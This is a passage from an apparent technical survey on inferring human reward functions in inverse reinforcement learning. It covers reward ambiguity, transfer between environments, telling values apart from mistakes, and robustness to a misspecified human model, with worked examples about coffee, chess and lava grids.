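w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

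has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary between states. Put less formally, no shaping that stays hidden in one setting may also stay hidden in the other. A change of discount factor is enough in the two-state example. With γ = 0.9 and working doors, so to speak, a person with the second row's rewards would leave state 1 only 17% of the time, while the indifferent person would still leave half the time.

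A deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last step there is no future to weigh, so if nothing depends on where the person ends up, their choices reflect immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a task with a known end identifies a reward function that doesn't change over time. They also consider the case where reward depends only on the state. In the example, this assumption forces v(1) and v(2) to be equal and so picks out the indifferent person. That result depends heavily on the assumption, which would be wrong for anyone who cares how they get something as well as whether they get it.

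With perfect knowledge of the policies, any difference between the environments that satisfies the condition is enough, but with real data it may not be. Suppose "move" fails only 1% of the time in the second setting. The condition holds, but the second row now predicts that the person chooses "move" in state 1 about 50.4% of the time, and it takes about 70,000 observed choices to distinguish that from 50% by two standard errors. When "move" always fails, seven choices are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which two environments formally satisfy the condition but barely differ. The exact opposite of the true reward function explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly but performs very poorly in a third environment. They replace the yes-or-no condition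 with a measure of the angles between the ambiguities that the two environments leave.

How much a machine can learn about the reward also depends on the environment in which it is taught. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments, A and B. Teaching in A yields a reward function that works in both, but teaching only in B, even with unlimited ideal feedback, leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in A.

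### When the ambiguity matters

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose "move" fails 1% of the time, and we add 990 to the reward for a failed move and subtract 10 from the reward for a successful one. The expected reward doesn't change, since 0.01 × 990 − 0.99 × 10 = 0, so the person's behaviour stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*. They prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only ambiguities left. Exact optimality leaves many more, because behaviour doesn't reveal any change to the reward that preserves the optimal actions.

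If the machine will act in the environment where it watched the person, with the same discount factor, a noisy person tells it all it needs. Every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. A perfectly optimal person tells it less. An owner who makes coffee every single morning reveals nothing about tea and hot chocolate, which is awkward for a robot whose coffee machine has broken. An owner who makes coffee on 70% of mornings, tea on 20% and chocolate on 10% has ranked all three. It may seem odd that mistakes make someone easier to understand, but the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the person thinks it is. (This depends on the machine knowing the form of the noise, which is a good deal to ask.)

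A reward function inferred in one environment may not work in another. If the failure rate of "move" rises from 1% to 2%, the redistributed rewards no longer average out, since 0.02 × 990 − 0.98 × 10 = 10, and "move" looks better by 10 than before. Skalse and Abate prove that a machine can't guarantee a successful transfer if the transition probabilities change at all. Whatever the true reward function is, some of the reward functions that fit the original behaviour differ as much in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

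This is often less serious than it sounds, because the proof allows rewards as extreme as 990 points for a failed move. For bounded rewards that depend only on the state and action, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give conditions under which a reward function learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the environment. The two-state example behaves this way too. When "move" fails 1% of the time, the rival reward functions give predictions of 50% and 50.4%, so the machine can hardly tell them apart, but it also has little to lose by confusing them. The danger comes from a large change, or from a small change combined with an extreme reward. In either case the data can't settle which reward function is right, so the machine has to rely on its prior.

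Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the ambiguity by the harm it could do in the machine's task. For each thing the machine could do, they find the largest loss under any reward function that fits the evidence, and they choose the option for which this loss is smallest. In the earlier setting where "move" always fails in state 1, if the two rows of the table are the only candidates, the machine can safely choose "move", which is at least as good as "stay" under both. The ambiguity is then harmless, although the correct row is still unknown. A third candidate, v = (0, 4), fits the original behaviour equally well but makes "stay" better by 2. If it is included, the machine can do no better than toss a coin, with an expected loss of up to 1 at every step. Lazzati and Metelli call this unavoidable worst-case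 loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, the machine needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

### Choosing what to watch

An experimenter who can build any environment can remove the experimental ambiguity quickly. Amin and Singh first offer an optimal agent direct choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each time, until they find the best state and the worst. They then offer every other state against a gamble between those two and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, it values that state at 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Since the experimenter can test all the states at once, they need only about 21 environments to value 100 states to within 0.01: seven to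 find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to value the rest.

Few experimenters have that much power. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average.

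In ordinary life a machine can't choose its environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that faces one task after another on behalf of the same person. Each task has its own known reward, for parking the car, say, and the person also has preferences that hold across all tasks, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If that policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates what they would have done.

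The machine keeps a region of possible preferences and acts on the one at its centre. When it makes a mistake, its plan scores at least as high as the person's under the central guess, but lower under the true preferences. It can therefore discard every guess on the wrong side of a cut through the centre. If the preferences consist of d unknown numbers, the machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε) mistakes, whatever order the tasks come in. It may never identify the preferences. For example, watching someone who only ever parks in an empty street reveals nothing about their preferences regarding neighbours, but the machine doesn't need to know those preferences to park there.

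With ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee still allows more than 1,000 mistakes, and it counts every mistake above the tolerance equally, however large. Amin and colleagues also prove that every method makes a number of mistakes that grows with d when the tasks come in the worst possible order. If the machine can pick the tasks instead, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states, and the known task rewards fix the units, leaving only an added constant uncertain.

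Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle course, in which the machine chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first tries each in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then asks for demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about what it still doesn't know. They prove that the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. In an environment that isn't on the list, there may be an extra error that no number of demonstrations can reduce, because it comes from features of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

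They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, with a simulated expert who valued three goal squares. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as trying the mazes in rotation did after 100. It often picked mazes that the expert couldn't solve. If walls block all three goals and the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. In a separate test on 1,000 unseen environments, its worst loss after training on a varied set was about half that of a method trained on one fixed environment. These results assume that the machine is given the expert's noise level and the features the reward could depend on.

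### People whose plans change with time

All of this assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate per step. Behavioural scientists have found that *hyperbolic* discounting usually fits people's behaviour better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the effect with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

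What they do depends on how they handle the change. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins. So the same reward function can produce three different behaviours, and inferring it requires knowing which type of person is being observed.

Suppose the machine is given the person's type (resolute, naïve or sophisticated) and their exact discounting and noise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naïve and sophisticated people still leaves an ambiguity much like potential shaping, but adapted to their way of discounting. This ambiguity causes trouble if the machine plans with exponential discounting, as most planning methods do. For all three types, in nearly all environments with a definite end, every reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same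 behaviour in the person but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person's discounting and the exponential discounting agree about the first step of delay. Otherwise, even unlimited observation that let the machine predict every visit to the gym would not reveal which plan is best for the person under exponential discounting.

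## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

So far, the designer has always supplied the model of how the person behaves. Even in the gym member example in the last section, the machine had been given the person's type. But people make many kinds of mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. A machine may therefore have to infer a person's goals and their mistakes at the same time.

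Suppose a chess player leaves their queen undefended and loses. The player may have wanted to win and blundered, as most onlookers would say, or may have wanted to lose, to cheer up a friend, and played well to that end. *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) compares professionals' tournament moves with a rational benchmark. A comparison like this can count mistakes only if we already know that the players want to win, because giving away the queen is a good move for a player who wants to lose.

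Economists have the same difficulty. They traditionally judged people's well-being from their choices by assuming that people are fully rational, as Kőszegi and Rabin describe in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. On that assumption, a chess player who blunders away the queen wanted to lose it. Better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because a machine might predict every blunder and still be unable to determine whether to prevent it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano urges researchers to pay particular attention to how they model people's mistakes, especially when a machine is meant to do better than the person it learns from.

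### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The *planner* p is the process, rational or not, that turns R into a policy π:

π = p(R)

The planner p contains all of the person's skill, biases and oversights. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the machine already has the person's whole policy π, as in the last section. It still has to split π into p and the reward function R.

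Their first theorem is that any reward function fits the observed behavior. For any R, the planner could be the rule "follow π, whatever the reward", which gives p(R) = π. The chess player might want to win, to lose or to keep a knight at the edge of the board, and some planner would produce the moves we saw for each of these aims. Observing a rational person in a second environment can narrow down the reward, but it doesn't have to when the planner is unknown, because the planner can also specify what the person does there.

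This ignorance can lead to high *regret*, which is the reward lost by not acting optimally for the true reward. Suppose a robot must make coffee or tea, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it makes coffee, its regret could be as high as 2, because coffee might be worth −1 and tea 1. If it tosses a coin to decide, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy has a lower maximum expected regret.

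The same limit of one half holds in general. Let G be the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is largest. Whatever policy the robot follows, it falls short of the best by some part of G. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the robot's policy now falls short by the rest of G. One of the two shortfalls must be at least G/2, and both reward functions fit the person's behaviour. So even complete knowledge of the behaviour can't guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible.

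Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. In the published NIPS reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018), one reviewer sees little novelty in this part and considers the result about simplicity the main contribution.

### Do simpler explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations of behavior are among the simplest of all. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This is a problem for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, which scientists usually use to reject ones that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores the reward. The table applies the absurd explanations to the chess player.

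| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What would maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tries to win, but overlooks things | Winning is good | Playing better moves |
| Indifferent planner | Plays these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for any other | Repeating the blunder |
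| Anti-greedy planner | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for any other | Any move the player wouldn't make |
| Negated twin | The ordinary planner, with the sign of its reward reversed | Losing is good | Losing |

The three middle explanations are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that specifies a planner and reward function which together produce π. Running that program gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into a planner that always follows π, or into a reward for doing whatever π does. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

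The negated twin is the ordinary explanation with the sign of the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back before using it. Both explanations produce the same moves, and the twin's program is hardly any longer, but its reward function is the exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. We could count slower programs as more complex, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy and anti-greedy planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow an explanation that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

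### How much of this is proved

Unlike the bound on regret and the theorem that any reward fits, the results about simplicity depend on how we measure simplicity, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward, and every other explanation takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions just described are short. Given that definition, their formal propositions follow in a few lines.

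Even a "slightly longer" explanation can be much less probable, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the true explanation were 20 bits shorter than the absurd ones, a difference of less than three characters of ordinary text, the prior would favour it by about a million to one. Simplicity therefore misleads the machine about the three middle rows only if the true explanation is no shorter than the ones in those rows.

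Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and give three arguments for it. First, a true account of someone has to specify the size of each of their biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, so any account involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

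These arguments make it likely that the true explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might do so by computing the person's real aims and biases. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that program and add to it. An earlier draft built a similar assumption into a formal theorem. The NIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, though the rebuttal later persuaded the reviewer.

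The negated twin is harder to dismiss because it is always about as long as the true explanation. Which of the two is shorter may depend on notation. A control engineer would naturally describe the chess player as minimising a cost, with losing as the high-cost outcome. That description is valid, but a machine that mistakenly treated the costs as rewards would help the player lose.

This reasoning does not defeat physics, even though a law stating "these events happen" fits everything that has ever happened, because physicists can test rival laws on new events. The explanations in the table, however, predict the same move by the player in every position, so no further game can separate them.

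### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Here, the behaviour is what is, and the reward function is what ought to be. The gap also appears in Bayes' rule. With an unknown planner, the likelihood becomes

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summing over planners p

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Earlier methods put all of that probability on one planner, such as the Boltzmann-rational one.

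Armstrong and Mindermann argue that telling values apart from mistakes requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. "Tournament players usually want to win" is one example. Because people often agree about each other's mistakes, they conclude that people must already share assumptions of this kind.

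One approach is to trust people's own judgement of their mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen reports an experiment in which people first said which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules. These revisions are useful evidence of what people regard as a mistake, but treating the revised choice as the true preference is still an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point to older experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

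Another possibility is to examine how the person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The decision is the same either way, but if we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. We would still need to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is much harder with a brain than with labelled computer code.

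### Naming the biases

A more practical reply is to give the machine a short list of planners. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for random noise, false beliefs, and naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. Their program computes a joint posterior over combinations of these with different preferences.

In one example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into the shop instead. Another branch of the same doughnut shop was closer to where they started, so a well-informed person who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone there. The program infers that the walker is either very erratic or naïve about temptation. If they are naïve, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts at the door.

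In another example, a person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour around the doughnut shop on the café trip. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency infers the opposite, because the person chose doughnuts two times out of three. Evans and colleagues put the same question to 50 people, and 54% said the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This near-even split only weakly supports the program's answer. The result also only compares the program with human judgement, since there was no known true preference to check either answer against.

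The list of planners rules out the explanation that the person has the negated reward and acts against it, because every planner on the list pursues its reward, however clumsily. We can partly check the list by testing its predictions. A naïve walker should keep giving in to temptation on similar routes, and a sophisticated one should keep taking detours. But the program also treats the person's undiscounted utility as their real preference, which means it favors the plan they made at home over the craving they feel at the shop door. Predicting where they will eat can't show that this is right.

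### Learning the planner

If a list of biases is bound to be incomplete, perhaps the machine can learn from data how a person plans. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some explanations of the person's behavior, but it doesn't distinguish someone who maximizes a reward from someone who minimizes its negative. They therefore also assume either that the machine knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

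When the rewards in some tasks are known, the machine uses those tasks to train a neural network to reproduce the person's policy from the reward and the task's layout. It then freezes the network and, in each new task, adjusts a guessed reward until the network's output matches what the person does. When no rewards are known, it trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together.

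Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. The demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. The score was the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function. The method with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the one with a near-optimal start averaged 86.4%. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with the same kind of network gave 79.7%, and assuming optimality gave 67.0%.

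When they learned the planner and rewards together without the near-optimal start, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was better at predicting what demonstrators would do. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly after the walls had moved, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The model that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing useful about the reward, which is the problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in a working system.

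Learning the planner lowered scores, because the network only approximated planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact hand-written planner scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling the planner in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where both are known. On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a version of this method scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator.

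They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal, like someone pointing. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. In a simpler reaching task, the method could even learn from demonstrations that consistently headed for the wrong place, provided that the right place could be worked out from the wrong one. Even a demonstrator who always does the opposite of what they want can be interpreted if the training data include what they wanted.

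The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score on a version of the pick-and-place task was 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training behaviour.

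When the rewards for some tasks are known, these labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well. In a simulator, the labels are correct by construction. For real people, someone has to decide what the person wanted in the training tasks, which is again a normative assumption, though often an easy one. A researcher can test the method on held-out labelled tasks, but this doesn't show whether the person behaves similarly in the unlabelled tasks, which are the ones that matter.

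Suppose a chess player makes a serious mistake on 2% of moves in tournaments, where we can safely assume they want to win (these numbers are invented). Against their young niece, they make ten serious mistakes in 40 moves. If their planner is the same in both settings, the chance of making that many mistakes while trying to win is less than one in a hundred million. A machine that assumes this will conclude that they don't want to beat her. That may well be right, but they could also have played badly because they were cooking dinner at the same time.

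### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before learning what they enjoy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each one.

One assumption is that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The machine can then do well by recommending whatever the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret is at most f(T) after T choices, the machine's total regret is at most f(T) + 1. But the machine may learn nothing about the person's other preferences, like the robot whose owner made coffee every morning.

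The machine can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational about their own estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. It then infers the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 picks thrillers and comedies equally often for 20 evenings, then picks thrillers 80% of the time. The true difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.39. After 40 evenings the viewer has watched about 26 thrillers and 14 comedies, so the machine's estimate is log(26/14), or about 0.62. After 400 evenings the estimate is about 1.30, because the first 20 evenings are a small part of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way if the person learns fast enough, although the guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some options.

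If we assume that people eventually learn what is good for them, we can choose between explanations that fit their behavior equally well. For example, the assumption rules out the explanation that a chess player who keeps winning is trying to lose and making mistakes, since that player would have learned how to lose by now. But a machine that sees only someone's choices can check whether they have stopped changing, not whether they match what the person wants. A smoker may keep smoking for twenty years while wanting to quit.

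## How far off is the inferred reward when the model of the person is wrong?

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from an unknown planner, so designers have to assume a model of the person, and that model will be wrong to some degree. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, designers can make steady progress by improving their models. Otherwise, a machine that is wrong about one habit could end up badly wrong about what the person wants.

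### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen. They measure the error in the human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's real probability and its predicted probability. A perfect model scores zero. The machine picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable, and the error in the reward is the squared distance between that θ and the true one.

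When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny divergence can still allow a huge error in θ. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and likes high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The machine sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is near 0, and this person greatly overrates numbers in a tiny interval ending at 1. The interval is so narrow that the model's predictions are almost perfect overall, yet the only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues show how to construct such a person for any model and any set of observations. They think such a person is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly where the data are.

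Under stronger assumptions they prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over possible datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. One assumption is that the correct human model would single out the true θ, which sets aside all problems of identifiability. The other is that the real policy and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in θ, meaning that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

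Even where the assumption holds, c may be very small. Let θ be how much more an owner values coffee than tea, and let the machine assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. If θ is 1, the model predicts coffee on 73% of mornings. If the owner actually makes it on 75%, the machine infers that θ is 1.1. If θ is instead 9.2, the model predicts coffee on 99.99% of mornings, and if the owner makes it on 99.9%, the machine infers 6.9. The divergence is about 0.001 in both cases, but the error in θ is 0.1 in the first and 2.3 in the second, because a large change in θ barely affects behaviour when one choice is already almost certain.

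The same paper bounds the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor, but the bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.91, the bound is about 4.4. For comparison, a model that gave a 1% chance to an action the person always takes would have a divergence of 4.6.

In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the errors were much less extreme. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence between the model and the person, but no faster than in proportion. Some simulations used small grids in which a person could cross dangerous ground to a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth less, and the machine had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping, and others undervalued the future. In a lunar-landing game, the machine had to infer the position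 of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

They also recorded landings by ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These pilots generally failed to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers blended the machine's model of a near-perfect pilot with the imitation policy. The more weight they gave the imitation, the better the machine estimated the pad's position. This is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to infer, and the blend moved straight towards an accurate model of the pilots. Researchers who don't already have such a model may fix one bias and leave another in place.

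### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach and work out exactly which errors each standard human model can absorb when the machine has unlimited data. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this to errors of different sizes. Let f be the human model that the machine assumes and g the real link from rewards to behaviour. Then f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if:

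- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is also at most ε;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the most important. If the true reward function is R₂, the machine observes the policy g(R₂) and infers some R₁ that would produce this policy under f. The condition requires R₁ to be close to R₂.

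Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have little to do with each other. Hong and colleagues use the plain distance between the reward values, which doesn't always reflect differences in ranking. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing any preference, while a very small reward function and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

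| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus | Some, but with no simple description |

A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward here, so the machine still ranks the options correctly. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea to an owner with β = 1, a machine that assumes β = 5 infers a difference of 0.2 but still ranks coffee above tea. The scale matters when the machine has to weigh the inferred reward against a penalty it knows from another source. A trip to the shop with a penalty of 0.7 is worth making for a gain of 1 but not for a gain of 0.2. With only a few observations, a β that is too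 high can also make the machine confident of the wrong preference, as we saw earlier.

The 2024 paper also proves that if the observed policy can differ slightly from the model's prediction in any way at all, no continuous human model is ε-robust for any ε below 1. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous. Suppose an owner makes coffee on 50.1% of mornings. A tiny disturbance could lower this to 49.9%, and the machine would then rank the drinks the wrong way round. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can be large and still express only a slight preference if its large rewards cancel out through potential shaping. But the distance ignores scale, so this reversal counts as much as any other, even though a nearly indifferent owner loses very little if the machine makes the wrong drink.

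### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Errors about how people discount the future, or about how the world works, are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour under a human model, then any error in the discount factor rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

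Suppose someone can walk home directly or through a café. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.91. If we take any reward function that fits their behaviour under the machine's assumption, add 910 to the reward for entering the café, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it, the changes cancel at 0.91, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. The new reward function therefore fits just as well. At the person's real discount factor, the changes make the café route worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 more. If the machine kept using 0.91 on the same streets, it would still pick the right route, because the errors in its reward function and discount factor would cancel. It can pick the wrong one when it uses the reward function with another discount factor or in another place.

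Wrong beliefs about the environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. (Moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and moves straight up or down are worth 0.) Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. A machine that wrongly believes the grid is not slippery infers from this behaviour that the person likes moving directly right, even if the true reward for that move is −1.

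These theorems seem to contradict the bound that Hong and colleagues give for wrong discount factors because the two papers consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits, and in their grids the value of the goal is the only unknown, which rules out a reward of 910 for entering a café. Skalse and Abate allow any number for each combination of state, action and next state, and a single bad pair of reward functions breaks their guarantee. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can restore the guarantee. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. A designer who restricts the rewards needs to be sure that the true reward function is still allowed.

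### Misjudging what the person could have done

The machine also needs the correct set of options the person was choosing between. If the set is wrong, good evidence can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Suppose a robot is trying to find out whether its owner likes salt (the numbers are invented). The reward for a meal is θ times its salt in grams, where θ is 1 or −1 with equal prior probability, and β = 1. The owner dislikes salt. The canteen has soup with 3 grams and pizza with 4 grams, and the owner takes the soup. A salad with 1 gram sold out before they arrived.

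| Options the robot assumes | Chance of soup if the owner dislikes salt | Chance of soup if the owner likes salt | Posterior that the owner dislikes salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and pizza (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Soup, pizza and salad | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Soup and salad | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If a robot's model includes the salad but not the pizza, the owner appears to have chosen the saltiest meal available. After five lunches like this, the robot assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the owner liking salt. More data only increases its confidence, which gives it less reason to let the owner overrule it.

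Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids with patches of lava, where a person demonstrated the best route they knew of. They measured the robot's loss, meaning how much worse it did than it would have done with the right list of options. For the kind of error in the bottom row of the table, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. For the kind in the middle row, where the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one that the person didn't have, the average was 0.23. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the damage came from a minority of cases.

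In another example, the person assumed that a route had to end at the goal. The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that they had rejected the better route, and lost 0.67 as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. A robot can also detect some mistakes. If someone takes an option that isn't on its list of the person's options, the list must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a cautious policy. It gets no such warning in the canteen example, because soup is on every list.

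### When a known bias helps

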